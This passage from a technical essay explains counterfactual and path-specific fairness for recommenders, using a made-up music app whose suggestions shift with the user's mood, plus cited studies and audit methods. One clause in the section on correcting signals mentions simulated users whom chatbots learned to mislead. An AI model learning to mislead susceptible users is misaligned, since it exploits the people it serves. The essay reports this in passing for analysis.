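The comparison takes three steps, shown here with the example app's made-up equations. Suppose that on a low evening (M = 1) his request for calm has strength W = 1.2 and his lingering measures X = 1.5. First, we calculate the noise terms, which represent everything about tonight that the equations don't explain. These are 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7 for the request and 1.5 − 0.6 − 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.42 for the lingering. Second, we set his mood to ordinary (M = 0) and keep the noise terms the same. Third, we recalculate the rest. W falls to 0.7, X falls to 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.42 = 0.70, and the calm album's score falls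 from 1.80 to 0.98. Full invariance requires this difference of 0.82 to be zero.

The simplest way to do that is to use only information that mood doesn't influence, which Kusner and colleagues prove is sufficient. Tonight's mood can't have changed the man's language or what he played last year. Last night's listening is less safe, because the same low mood may have already begun by then. Alternatively, the app could use the two noise terms, which measure how much he asks and lingers beyond what his mood explains. This keeps more information but depends on the equations being right, and Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fully test such equations, even with experimental data on every variable.

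A mood-blind recommender can easily fail the requirement, as the example app does. Leaving out the attribute can even cause the failure. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that ignores race and charges more for red cars will overcharge members of that race. If the relationships are linear, adding race to the model corrects this by letting it subtract the part of the preference that race explains. An app may likewise need to measure mood to remove mood's influence from late-night browsing data, which is awkward when privacy law discourages collecting mood data.

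### A thousand sessions

Suppose a music app serves 1,000 sessions, and the user is in a low mood in 200 of them. In either mood, 20% of users always want calm music, 40% want it only when they are low, and 40% never want it. The sessions divide as follows:

| Type of user | Low mood | Ordinary mood |
|---|---|---|
| Always wants calm music | 40 | 160 |
| Wants it only when low | 80 | 320 |
| Never wants it | 80 | 320 |

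If users state their wants accurately and the app follows them, all 1,000 sessions match.

Under full invariance, even an app with perfect knowledge of the three types must make one choice for each type and keep to it in both moods. Calm music suits the first type in all 40 + 160 = 200 sessions, and other music suits the third in all 80 + 320 = 400. For the second type, calm music would suit 80 sessions and other music 320, so the app plays other music. In total, the app plays suitable music in 200 + 400 + 320 = 920 sessions.

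An app that uses only mood to infer what users want plays calm music to everyone who is low and other music to everyone else. Its choice matches what users want in 40 + 80 = 120 low sessions and 320 + 320 = 640 ordinary ones, for a total of 760. An app that plays non-calm music to everyone matches what they want in 80 + 320 + 320 = 720 sessions.

| Rule | Low mood (200) | Ordinary mood (800) | Total |
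|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the stated want | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Full invariance, types known | 120 | 800 | 920 |
| Infer from mood alone | 120 | 640 | 760 |
| Non-calm music for everyone | 80 | 640 | 720 |

Full invariance has an overall match rate of 92%, but all 80 misses fall on people in a low mood. Their match rate is only 60%, and those who want calm music only when low never get it. Guessing from mood what people want does no better on low evenings, because it plays calm music to 80 people who never want it. It does much worse on ordinary evenings, because it doesn't play calm music to the people who always want it.

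Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, derive a formula for the smallest loss of accuracy that full invariance can cause. For an app that predicts the chance that someone wants calm music, and measures its mistakes by squared error, the loss is

variance of mood × average of (change in that chance between moods)²

With 20% of sessions low, the variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The chance changes from 0 to 1 for 40% of users and stays the same for the rest, so the average change is 0.4 and the loss is 0.16 × 0.4 = 0.064. For the users whose preferences change, the best invariant prediction is 20% every evening, which matches their average but is wrong each time. The loss is greatest when low and ordinary sessions are equally common. A fully invariant recommender would then miss 200 sessions in 1,000 instead of 80.

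The formula assumes that mood is unrelated to a user's type and that the app can work out the type exactly from what it observes. The first assumption could easily fail, for instance if people who are often in a low mood are more likely to want calm music.

When users open the app without asking for anything, an app that can identify the changeable users could infer their mood and play calm music when they seem low. Suppose its mood detector recognises 70% of low evenings and wrongly flags 20% of ordinary ones. It gains 0.7 × 80 = 56 matches and loses 0.2 × 320 = 64, which leaves 912, 8 fewer than under full invariance. Ordinary evenings are four times as common, so the detector helps only if its flagging rate is more than four times as high on low evenings as on ordinary ones. Full invariance therefore loses the most matches when users have said what they want, and may lose none when the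 app has to infer it.

These figures measure matches, not benefits. The experiments on sad music had mixed results, so some of the 80 people might have been no worse off with something livelier.

### Equal shares are not enough

A company might instead check that the app recommends calm music equally often to people in each mood. This is a test of statistical independence, a requirement that discrimination researchers call demographic parity. It doesn't need a causal graph, but it is a weaker requirement.

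In the thousand sessions, full invariance gives calm music to 20% of users in each mood. Suppose that on low evenings the app instead took calm music away from the 40 people who always want it and gave it to 40 of those who want it only when low. The share would still be 20% and the total still 920. But mood would now change the music in 80 sessions, and 40 people who always want calm music would lose it because they felt low.

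Mood can also influence a recommendation that equal shares of users in each mood receive, if mood and the recommendation have a common cause. Makhlouf and colleagues give an invented example in which schools fire 5.8% of teachers whose classes start the year weak and the same share of those whose classes start strong. The school's neighbourhood affects both the class and the firing. The schools would fire 13% of teachers if every class started weak, but 4.4% if every class started strong. This difference doesn't show in the records because the harshest treatment falls on the few teachers with weak classes in rich neighbourhoods. Late shifts could hide an influence of mood in the same way if they affect both mood and the recommendation.

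Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that any predictor with equal shares becomes counterfactually fair if one builds a suitable causal model around it. Ricardo Silva, who helped write the original definition, objected that a model built for this purpose need not describe the real world. His note, *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), gives examples in which shares are equal but individuals would have received different predictions.

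Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, found a more precise connection, which is that counterfactual fairness in their model is the same as equal distributions among people who share an underlying trait, such as academic ability. In the music example, the trait is the type of user. The swap fails the test because users who always want calm music get it on every ordinary evening but never on evenings when their mood is low.

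### A policy that everyone would reject

The thousand sessions are invented, but a more general result suggests that such losses are hard to avoid. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) considers a college that can admit only a fixed share of its applicants. The people with a say in admissions differ in how much they value racial diversity, but they agree on which applicants are worth admitting and on how to rank applicants of the same race.

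A policy is *strongly Pareto dominated* if the college has another feasible policy that all of these people would prefer. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that, for almost every possible population of applicants, every counterfactually fair policy is strongly Pareto dominated. "Almost every" is used in a technical sense that allows exceptions, but they are as rare as a dart landing exactly on a line of no width. The proof also requires applicants' value to the college to vary smoothly, without large groups tied at exactly the same value.

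In a simulation of 100,000 applicants by Nilforoshan and colleagues, counterfactual fairness turned admission into a lottery. Other policies produced both more graduates and a more diverse class. A second theorem explains why admission became a lottery. The college knew only race and test scores, and race influenced the scores. An applicant with any given score might have had any other score if their race had been different, so a counterfactually fair policy had to ignore scores. If the college had also recorded age, which race doesn't affect, it could have admitted people by age alone. The theorem doesn't apply if a change of race would shift everyone's score by the same number of points, because the college could then set a different threshold for each group. The researchers think real effects are rarely so uniform.

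The admissions lottery is mostly a poor guide to recommendations, because race can influence nearly everything a college knows about an applicant, while tonight's mood can't influence what someone enjoyed last year. A mood-invariant music app can still learn a lot about its users from their past listening, which is how it reaches 920 matches. But it might have to ignore nearly everything they do tonight, since their mood can influence that.

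The result about dominated policies applies only partly to recommendations. It concerns yes-or-no decisions under a limit, but playing a calm song for one person doesn't prevent others from hearing it. It fits better when an app has a fixed number of discounts to give away. The result also shows that a better policy exists, but not how much better it is.

The theorem's most important assumption is that people agree about what is valuable. A music company and its listener usually both want the listener to get a song he likes. A lender may think the best time to offer a man a loan is an evening when he feels low, while the man would prefer not to see the offer then. A policy that sells more loans by timing offers to low moods would not be better for both of them, so the theorem gives no reason to allow it.

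The theorem also covers rules that forbid only some paths, so allowing mood to influence recommendations through a stated want doesn't avoid the result when its assumptions hold. Nilforoshan and colleagues suggest deciding which outcomes are desirable and choosing the policy that best achieves them, without restricting the paths. For mood, an app could aim for choices that people will still endorse later. This is appealing in principle, but Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to estimate effects and find out people's preferences. A restriction on paths is more useful when a company can't measure what is good for its users, or has little reason to try.

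Rosenblatt and Witter discuss the second theorem only for what it implies about equal shares. They accept that equal shares don't guarantee counterfactual fairness once someone has specified the causal model, but reply that their argument lets them choose the model. Silva was answering other critics, but his note contains two relevant defences. He argues first that counterfactual fairness restricts predictions, not final decisions. A college could predict grades fairly and then reserve places for students from poor families. This defence helps less with a recommender, which usually shows whatever scores highest. He also argues that designers can choose the most accurate of the fair predictors, so they needn't predict at random. That is true, but the theorem already applies to the best policy that satisfies the restriction.

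### The case for full invariance

Full invariance rules out every path from mood to recommendations, so nobody has to decide which paths are acceptable, but the acceptable ones are lost too. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that, if nothing else influences both gender and admission, counterfactual fairness would require Berkeley to admit men and women at equal rates, even though choice of department explained the gap. Kusner and colleagues offered a version that allows some paths for cases like this. Ruling out every path still has an advantage when the person choosing which to allow works for the company that profits from them.

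If a lender may respond to mood only through what users say they want, it could still add a late-night button reading "Tough day? See what might help" and count each tap as a loan request. Each new button would give mood another permitted way to affect the offer. Full invariance prevents this because it also blocks mood's influence through taps.

The accuracy lost through full invariance may also matter less than it seems. Kusner and colleagues tested their method on records of 21,790 law students. The typical error in predicting first-year grades rose from 0.873 with all the data to 0.918 or 0.929 with their fair predictors, an increase of 5% or 6%. They believed that the grades reflected bias, so some of the lost accuracy was in predicting a flawed measure.

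*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023) shows that a counterfactually fair predictor can be the most accurate one for an unbiased population if the training data have certain kinds of selection bias. Similarly, if low moods lead people to buy things they send back, a mood-invariant predictor might forecast sales less well but forecast what people keep better. The theorem doesn't establish this, because a regretted purchase is a faulty measurement of what the buyer wanted, and the paper finds no simple conditions for that kind of error.

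Full invariance also has a loophole, because it restricts the use of anything that mood influences but not the events that cause a mood. A betting app could show more bonuses to a man whose team has just lost, since the team would have lost whatever his mood. Kusner and colleagues say that designers should typically protect such causes too, for example by protecting a mother's race along with her child's. Silva considers this a value judgement that the definition leaves open. This applies to mood because a broken boiler, for instance, might both lower a man's mood and give him a good reason to borrow. Designers who choose full invariance still have to decide which causes of a low mood the app may use.

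### Which decisions should ignore mood

Full invariance, which keeps recommendations the same whatever the user's mood, is too strict for songs, films and search results. Users often know what they want, can say so, and lose little if they change their minds. Ignoring a request because the user made it in a low mood would fail them when the request matters most. Full invariance would also stop an app from offering a crisis helpline when despair leads someone to search for ways to harm themselves, because the app would have to respond as though they hadn't searched.

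Full invariance is a sensible default for prices and interest rates. A candle costs the shop the same to supply whatever the buyer's mood, so a customer could lose at most a discount offered because they were sad. Borrowers will be in other moods when most of their repayments are due, and one bad evening is probably weak evidence of whether someone will repay over a year. Companies can also comply without detecting anyone's mood, by basing prices on costs and credit terms on long-term financial records. A man who searches for a loan can still see the page he asked for, with the same rate he would get on a good day.

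The same default suits unrequested loan and gambling offers, except that designers might let mood reduce these offers but never increase them. Under strict invariance, an app could not withhold a gambling bonus because a user seemed low, even though a false alarm would do the user very little harm. But this exception would require the app to detect the user's mood, so it may be simpler to stop showing these offers to anyone late at night.

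Autoplay and social feeds are harder to judge because the user often hasn't asked for anything specific. Ignoring mood is a reasonable starting point there, since a poor mood detector can make recommendations worse even when people's wants do change with mood. A company that wants to use mood could test its detector on volunteers and ask them the next day whether they were glad of the recommendations.

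## Training a recommender to keep one influence and remove the other

If mood should affect a user's songs only through what he asks for, designers need a score that depends on the request but not on mood's other effects. Kilbertus and colleagues outline a procedure for linear models, in which each arrow in the causal graph has a single coefficient. It works only if the app has data on the user's mood.

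### The linear case

Consider one slot in the example app, with mood M, request W and signals X measured as before but with new made-up coefficients:

W = 0.5M + noise

X = 0.4M + 0.3W + noise

R = 1·W + 2·X + cM

The new term cM lets the score respond directly to mood, by an amount c that the designers set. If c = 0, a low mood raises the score by 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 through the request, by 0.5 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.3 through the request and then the signals, and by 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 through the signals alone, for a total of 1.6. If the designers label W as resolving, the 0.8 through the signals alone is unresolved influence.

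The first step is to replace W with η, a random draw from the distribution that requests have across all evenings. Requests then vary as much as they normally do, but no longer depend on mood. The second step is to substitute the equation for X into the equation for R:

R = η + 2(0.4M + 0.3η + noise) + cM = 1.6η + (0.8 + c)M + 2·noise

The third step requires R to have the same distribution in every mood. M appears only in the middle term, so 0.8 + c must be zero, which gives c = −0.8. In practice, training chooses the weights on W and X from data, and the designers constrain c to equal −0.4 × (weight on X).

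With this value, the score becomes R = W + 2(X − 0.4M). It still uses the behavioural signals, but first subtracts the part that mood added directly. Suppose that on a low evening a man's request measures 1.0 and his lingering 1.2. The uncorrected score is 3.4 and the corrected one is 2.6. If he had made the same request in an ordinary mood, his lingering would have been 0.8 and his score also 2.6. If the ordinary mood had weakened his request too, the score would have been 1.8, and the difference of 0.8 comes entirely from the change in what he asked for.

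| Design | Mood's effect through the request | Effect bypassing the request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction (c = 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Correction (c = −0.8) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Drop X and M | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Full invariance (c = −1.6) | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |

The last row is zero because two influences cancel. If two men make the same request and differ only in mood, the one in a low mood gets a score 0.8 lower. A designer who accepts the request as a good reason for a recommendation would consider that a fault.

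Training under the constraint can also bring back some of the influence that the designers meant to remove. Suppose users are in a low mood on a fifth of evenings, the noise in W has a variance of 1, and clicks follow W + 2X. People who ask for calm are more often in a low mood, and people in a low mood click more, so the best-fitting weight on W rises from 1 to 1.06. If the variance were only 0.1, requests would be a clearer sign of mood and the weight would rise to 1.46. The definition permits this because the extra influence passes through W, but the app is then using the request as a sign of mood. To avoid this, the designers can first fit the model with mood as an ordinary input, then keep the weights on W and X when they set c.

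### Why a mood-blind app can't make the correction

A mood-blind app has no cM term, so the third step requires 0.4 × (weight on X) to be zero, and the app has to drop X. Dropping X leaves an effect of 0.5 and loses the acceptable 0.3 that ran through the request and the signals. The designers could restore the 0.3 by raising the weight on W to 1.6, but the app would still lose everything else in X. Kilbertus and colleagues conclude that a predictor without access to the attribute cannot, in general, remove unresolved influence without also removing resolved influence. The correction therefore needs mood data, despite the legal limits on collecting it.

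The app needs evidence about mood from a source other than W and X, such as the user's answer to a question. If it estimates mood as a weighted sum of W and X, subtracting a multiple of that estimate only changes the weights on W and X, and the requirement still forces the overall weight on X to zero.

It also needs that evidence every evening. Volunteers who reported their moods for a month could help a company estimate the coefficient of 0.4, but applying the correction tonight requires evidence of how this man feels tonight.

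An app with several signals can partly remove the influence of mood by combining them. Suppose lingering is X₁ = 0.4M + 0.3W + noise, and repeated opening of the app is X₂ = 0.8M + noise. In X₁ − 0.5X₂, the mood terms cancel and the influence of the request remains. The volunteers' reports would supply the coefficients, and the app could then use the combination without knowing anyone's mood. The combination is noisier than lingering alone because it includes the noise in X₂. The method also depends on other users resembling the volunteers. If a low mood makes some people open the app more often and others put their phones away, the mood terms won't cancel for either group.

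### Limiting the effect along a path

Few real recommenders are linear, so the influence along a path is usually not a product of coefficients. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) defines it by a comparison that works for any equations. In the example, this means calculating the score twice, first with the man's mood ordinary throughout, then with his request as it would be in an ordinary mood but his signals as they would be in a low one. The average difference between the two scores is the *path-specific effect* along M→X→R, which is 0.8 in the linear example.

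They then choose the model that fits the data best among those whose estimated effect lies between two limits:

maximise the likelihood of the data, subject to lower limit ≤ estimated effect ≤ upper limit

The inputs are a causal graph, a decision about which paths are unacceptable, and records that include the sensitive attribute. Nabi and Shpitser suggest that a university could also set a minimum effect, instead of a maximum, along paths it wants to strengthen. A recommender's designers could similarly require that a stated want change the results by at least a certain amount.

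Nabi and Shpitser tested the method by using records of American defendants to predict who would reoffend. For illustration, they accepted race's influence through prior convictions but not its direct influence. In the unconstrained model, changing a defendant's race from white to Black while keeping prior convictions the same multiplied the odds of predicted reoffending by 1.3. They limited this factor to between 0.95 and 1.05, where 1 means no effect. This lowered accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, while leaving race out of the model lowered it to 64.0%.

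The constraint reduced accuracy much more in a second test, which predicted whether people had high incomes. In this test, the unacceptable influences were gender's direct influence and its influence through marital status. Accuracy fell from 82% to 72% under the constraint. Leaving gender out kept accuracy at 82% but didn't remove the unacceptable influence.

Part of the loss comes from how the method treats new cases. The constrained model describes a hypothetical fair world, but a new person's data come from the real one and already carry the unwanted influence. Nabi and Shpitser therefore average over the affected variables. In the income test, the constrained model used gender and background facts such as age and nationality, but not the person's own marital status, education or job. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) also treats prediction for new cases as a key difficulty.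 In a recommender, the simplest version would average over tonight's request as well as the browsing, which would remove the influence through the request that the method was meant to allow.

The method can also fail without any visible sign. In a simulation with a true direct effect of about 3, Nabi and Shpitser deliberately used a wrong model of the outcome. According to that model, the constraint had reduced the effect to between −0.5 and 0.5. A more robust estimator, which combines three models and is reliable if any two are correct, put the remaining effect at 3.07, so the constraint had not reduced it.

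Makhlouf and colleagues explain that even with the right graph, it may be impossible to estimate the size of the effect from the records. If money worries that the company can't observe make a man both browse late and accept loans, the company can't tell from its records how much late browsing itself leads him to borrow. Nabi and Shpitser suggest measuring the hidden cause, calculating bounds on the effect, or constraining a larger group of paths whose combined effect can be estimated. The last option is safe only if all the paths change the outcome in the same direction. Nabi and Shpitser reject deleting an arrow from the graph to make the calculation work, which they call "redefining success".

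*Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) keeps the same kind of constraint as the earlier work, but seeks the predictor with the smallest expected error rather than the model most likely to have produced the data. This suits a recommender, whose designers care more about its predictions than about a complete description of how people browse. The designers still have to judge which causal paths are unacceptable.

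### Correcting the signals

Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, keep what is particular to each person rather than averaging it away. They correct the variables that carry the unacceptable influence, then predict from the corrected values. In the linear example, their method first finds the noise in the man's lingering, 1.2 − 0.4 − 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.5. It then adds this noise to the equation for X without the mood term, which gives 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.5 = 0.8. The score is 1.0 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6, the same result as setting c = −0.8.

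This works well for a recommender because the 0.5 stays in the score. It might reflect the man's interest in a particular pianist, which would be just as relevant on another evening. For nonlinear equations, Chiappa and Gillam use neural networks to estimate the hidden noise. The estimate depends on the model being right, and any mood wrongly included in the noise estimate goes back into the score. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) proposes the more cautious approach of extracting hidden traits only from variables already known to be acceptable, then building any kind of predictor on them. In the example app, such a predictor could use the request but not X.

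Correcting everyone by the same amount can also hide harm to a minority. Suppose a low mood raises lingering by 0.8 in half of users and not at all in the rest. The average is still 0.4, so the app subtracts 0.4 from everyone's lingering on low evenings. A low mood then still raises the score by 0.8 for the first half and lowers it by 0.8 for the second. This result would satisfy a limit on the average path-specific effect. This matters because susceptibility may be concentrated in a few people, as it was among the simulated users whom chatbots learned to mislead. A better correction would depend on how each person's behaviour changes with mood, but estimating that requires many evenings of mood reports from each user.

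### A version for recommenders

The methods so far assume that designers can name and measure the variables along each path. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness for Recommender Systems* that the causes of clicks are mostly hidden. They follow Kilbertus and colleagues' sceptical viewpoint and assume that two hidden summaries of each user carry all the influence of sensitive features such as age and gender. U_f carries the acceptable influence, such as the effect of education on skills, and U_b carries the rest, such as stereotypes and the behaviour of earlier recommenders.

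To separate the two, Zhu and colleagues use a small set of recommendations that some users have reported as unfair. A neural network learns both summaries so that together they explain the user's clicks, while U_b also predicts the reported items. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict U_b from U_f and the sensitive features. The first network is trained to make this prediction as hard as possible, so that unacceptable influence doesn't leak into U_f. The researchers then discard U_b and train a new recommender on U_f alone.

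They tested it on job advertisements at LinkedIn, using age, gender and education as the sensitive features and treating the advertisements that users dismissed as unfair. The table shows how well each recommender recovered the jobs that users had interacted with, and how often dismissed jobs appeared among its top ten:

| Recommender | Recovery in top 20 (higher is better) | Dismissed jobs in top 10 (lower is better) |
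|---|---|---|
| Uses the sensitive features | 0.206 | 0.072 |
| Doesn't see them | 0.167 | 0.070 |
| Removes all their influence | 0.157 | 0.059 |
| Zhu and colleagues' method | 0.202 | 0.065 |

Hiding the features lowered accuracy by a fifth and barely reduced how often the recommender showed dismissed jobs. Zhu and colleagues' method achieved a little over half of the reduction that came from removing all influence, and lost less than 2% of the accuracy. To check that this reduction didn't come just from fitting the data less closely, they stopped training an ordinary recommender early, when it was about as accurate as theirs. That recommender still showed dismissed jobs almost as often as the fully trained one.

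The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. People dismiss job advertisements for many reasons, such as distance or pay, so fewer dismissals don't necessarily mean less unfairness. To protect privacy, Zhu and colleagues also ran the test on artificial users generated by a model of the LinkedIn data. They simulated the unfair influence in two further tests, based on films and video games, so they knew exactly what it was. In these two tests, the method reduced unfair items by 5% and 9% compared with the recommender that used the sensitive features, but these differences were smaller than the margins they reported.

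For mood, the reported items could be purchases that people cancelled, or recommendations that they weren't glad of when asked the next day. U_b would then describe whatever leads people to choices they don't endorse later. Zhu and colleagues found that the separation improved as more users reported items, so an app would have a reason to ask often. But mood, unlike age and gender, changes from one evening to the next, so the network would need a new pair of summaries for each session, learned from far less behaviour. The designers also couldn't directly confirm that U_f contained what the man wanted, because both summaries are unlabelled lists of numbers. An app that already records requests can use them directly, and needs hidden summaries only for the wants that people don't state.

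### Comparing people who made the same request

In *Algorithmic Decision Making with Conditional Fairness*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2020) have designers choose "fair variables" instead of using a causal graph. The decision must then be independent of the sensitive attribute among people with the same values of those variables. If the stated want is the fair variable and mood is the sensitive attribute, people who make the same request should get the same distribution of recommendations whatever their mood.

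For a yes-or-no recommendation, Xu and colleagues measure the remaining dependence by averaging the gap between groups over all values of the fair variable. Suppose 30% of users ask for calm, and the app shows the stress-relief course to 12% of them on low evenings and 4% on ordinary ones. For everyone else, the figures are 6% and 4%. The remaining dependence is 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.8 percentage points. During training, the system minimises

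prediction error + λ × remaining dependence

where a larger λ removes more of the dependence and usually costs more accuracy. This is a penalty and not a guarantee, so some dependence may remain.

The simple average stops working when users type requests in their own words, because almost no two requests are identical. Xu and colleagues therefore train an adversary to search for any function of the system's internal summary and the request that still varies with mood after subtracting the function's average for each request. If no such function exists, the summary is independent of mood given the request. They report that their method outperforms earlier ones most when the fair variable takes many values. But the adversary can search only the functions its network can represent, so if it finds none, it may be too weak.

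In the linear example, this approach also gives c = −0.8. It can give the wrong answer when something other than mood affects both the request and the behaviour. For example, people also ask for calm music when they study, and studying keeps them from browsing. Among people who ask for calm, those in an ordinary mood are more likely to be studying than those in a low mood, so they browse less. The penalty would remove this difference as if mood had caused it, even if mood had no direct effect on browsing. The designers don't have to defend a graph to use this method, but it still gives the right answer only for some graphs.

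### Wrong moods and wrong arrows

All these methods depend on accurate mood labels. Suppose an app asks users how they feel, and because some answers are careless, it flags 70% of low-mood evenings and wrongly flags 20% of ordinary ones. A low mood then raises the chance of a flag by only 50 percentage points. If the app subtracts 0.8 on each flagged evening, it removes 0.4 of the unresolved influence on average and leaves the other 0.4.

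The designers could double the correction to 1.6, which would give the scores the same average in both moods. But a man in a low mood whom the app failed to flag would still get a score 0.8 too high, and a man wrongly flagged on an ordinary evening would lose 1.6. Kilbertus and colleagues' third step requires the scores to have the same distribution in both moods, so the doubled correction would not satisfy it.

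A mistake in the graph has a similar effect. If the designers overlook the arrow from the request to the signals, they will attribute all of the difference in lingering between moods to mood's direct effect. They will estimate that effect as 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55 instead of 0.4, and set c to −1.1. This lowers mood's total effect to 0.5, removing the acceptable 0.3 along with the unresolved 0.8. A hidden common cause, such as late shifts, can cause the same overcorrection if it makes a simple comparison of low and ordinary evenings overstate mood's effect on browsing.

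*Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) develops tools for measuring how unfair a supposedly fair predictor becomes when hidden common causes are present. A company could apply the same approach to mood by calculating how much unresolved influence would remain across a range of plausible late-shift effects. Kilbertus also describes ways to train and check a model while users' sensitive data stay encrypted. This could make volunteers more willing to report their moods, but the company still wouldn't know the current moods of other users.

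Whether a correction is too large or too small matters more in some slots than in others. Too large a correction in the music slot removes calm music that a man would have enjoyed, while in the offer slot it shows fewer loans to a man in a low mood. When the estimates are uncertain, designers can reasonably use a middle value for music and the largest plausible correction for loans.

### Separate systems for content and offers

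A company can avoid most of these estimates by building two systems. The content ranker receives the stated want and the user's long-term taste. The offer system receives account details, older purchases and past refusals, but not tonight's requests, browsing or time of use. This follows a simple option in Kilbertus and colleagues' paper, giving a predictor only inputs that carry no unresolved influence. In the linear example, a content score based on W alone keeps an effect of 0.5, all through the request, and an offer score without W or X keeps none.

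This approach mainly hurts the music recommendations, because the ranker loses the useful signal in tonight's behaviour unless the designers let it use dwell time to choose among songs that already fit the request. However, neither system needs data on anyone's mood, and the designers don't have to justify a set of structural equations. For most music apps, this seems a better starting point than an elaborate correction based on poor mood data.

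The income and LinkedIn tests suggest that withholding the obvious signals may not be enough. A shared user profile might still contain a "last active" time that nobody thought of as a mood signal. The company can check for leakage by asking volunteers to report their moods and training a separate model to predict those reports from the offer system's inputs. The test should compare each person's low evenings with the same person's ordinary ones. Otherwise, the model might succeed just by recognising people who are often low, a different problem that may need a different remedy.

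Even an offer system without leaks can profit from low moods, because it learns from past sales. Suppose 4% of users buy the stress-relief course on ordinary evenings and 10% on low ones, and a fifth of evenings are low. Overall, the course then sells to 5.2% of users. A system with no mood data would rank it above a rival product that sells to 5% in every mood, and would show it to everyone every evening. A user's mood would not affect what they see, but the course would outrank its rival only because more people buy it when they are low.

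The company could fix this by training the offer system to count a purchase as a success only if the buyer still has it after a week. Changing the inputs can't fix it. If five of the six extra buyers in every hundred on low evenings cancel within the week, the course's overall rate falls to 4.2% and the rival comes first. If those five keep the course, the rate stays at 5.2% and the course stays ahead of the rival.

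## Testing which influence of mood remains

A company that has corrected its recommender, or split it into separate systems, still has to check that mood no longer affects recommendations in the ways it meant to prevent. Its logs of requests, behaviour, recommendations and sales may not settle this, even with unlimited data and volunteers' reports of their moods.

### Two apps with identical logs

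Kilbertus and colleagues prove this by building two causal graphs that produce exactly the same data. Their proof applies to any protected attribute, so we can use mood as the attribute. Let M be 1 on a low evening and −1 on an ordinary one, with both equally common. W is the strength of a man's request for calm, X is how much he lingers, and Y is whether he buys the stress-relief course.

In the first app, mood changes the request W, and W alone determines the chance of a purchase, 1/(1 + e^(−2W)). The most accurate score therefore uses only W. If the designers label the request as resolving, this score contains no unresolved influence.

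In the second app, mood (M) directly affects purchases (Y). People buy on 88% of low evenings and 12% of ordinary ones. People who are about to buy linger more (X), and the strength of the request is the sum of mood and lingering, W = M + X. The most accurate score (R) also adds mood and lingering, so mood reaches it along two unresolved paths, M→R and M→Y→X→R, neither of which passes through the request.

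The structural equations also make W equal M + X in the first app, so the two scores are always equal. A man in a low mood who lingers 0.5 has a request of 1.5 and a 95% chance of buying in either app. The proof shows that every combination of mood, request, lingering and purchase is equally common in both. An auditor who has only the logs can't tell which app produced them. Someone who can read the code can see which inputs the score uses, but not how mood affects those inputs.

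The match depends on an exact balance. In the second app, mood directly affects purchases, yet people who make equally strong requests buy equally often in either mood. Such data violate *faithfulness*, the assumption that two variables are unrelated only when the graph implies it. When faithfulness holds, unresolved influence can sometimes be detected from logs. But Kilbertus and colleagues argue that violations arise naturally when people design predictors. The correction for the linear app, for example, makes one influence of mood cancel another.

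### Effects that no experiment can measure

Experiments reveal more than logs, but they can't always isolate one influence. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, divide the paths from a cause to an outcome into those we want to measure and the rest. They prove that if a variable on a measured path also has an excluded route to the outcome, no set of experiments can, in general, determine the effect along the measured paths. They call this variable a *recanting witness* because it has to behave as if the cause had one value along the measured route and another along the excluded route. If there is no recanting witness and no hidden common cause, experiments are enough.

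In the example app, whether this problem arises depends on how the designers label the variables. If they label the request as resolving, they object only to M→X→R. The effect along this path is measurable because the signals have no other route to the recommendation. But if the designers object to every path through the signals and accept only M→W→R, the request is a recanting witness because it lies on both the acceptable path and an objectionable one, M→W→X→R.

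A mood version of the counterexample by Avin and colleagues shows what goes wrong. Suppose two thirds of users ask for calm on low evenings and one third do on ordinary evenings. Everyone who asks for calm lingers, and nobody else does. The app shows the course only to users who linger without asking for calm, so nobody sees it.

To isolate mood's influence through the signals, we imagine a man whose lingering is what it would be on a low evening, while the app receives the request he would make on an ordinary one. He sees the course if he is someone who asks for calm only when low. There are at least two possibilities:

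- Two thirds of users ask only when low, and the other third ask only when they are in an ordinary mood. The effect is 67 percentage points.
- One third always ask, one third ask only when low, and one third never ask. The effect is 33 percentage points.

Every experiment would give the same results in both populations, because nobody can observe the same person at the same moment in two moods.

Avin and colleagues point out that linear models are an exception, which is why we could divide mood's influence cleanly in the earlier examples. The limit still applies to other models. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) says that such effects generally can't be estimated without stronger assumptions about how the data arose. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) avoids comparisons across incompatible situations and considers only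 questions that a future randomised trial could test. Makhlouf and colleagues explain that hidden common causes can make even simple direct and indirect effects impossible to determine from any experiment.

A company can still answer narrower questions. It can start with tests that involve no users and run a trial only if those tests are inconclusive.

### Change the signals and keep the request

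The easiest test to run uses a copy of the recommender, so no user sees the result. An auditor takes the record of an evening when the man's mood was low and keeps his request, "something calm". She replaces the data on his late browsing and repeated opening of the app with values from one of his ordinary evenings, then runs the ranking again. She records how far each item moves and whether a loan or a paid course enters or leaves the offer slot.

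She should also change inputs one at a time. In the two apps with identical logs, changing the mood input from 1 to −1 while keeping the request at 1.5 and the lingering at 0.5 lowers the second app's score from 1.5 to −0.5 but leaves the first app's score unchanged. The logs couldn't distinguish the apps because they never include a mood of −1 with those values for the request and lingering.

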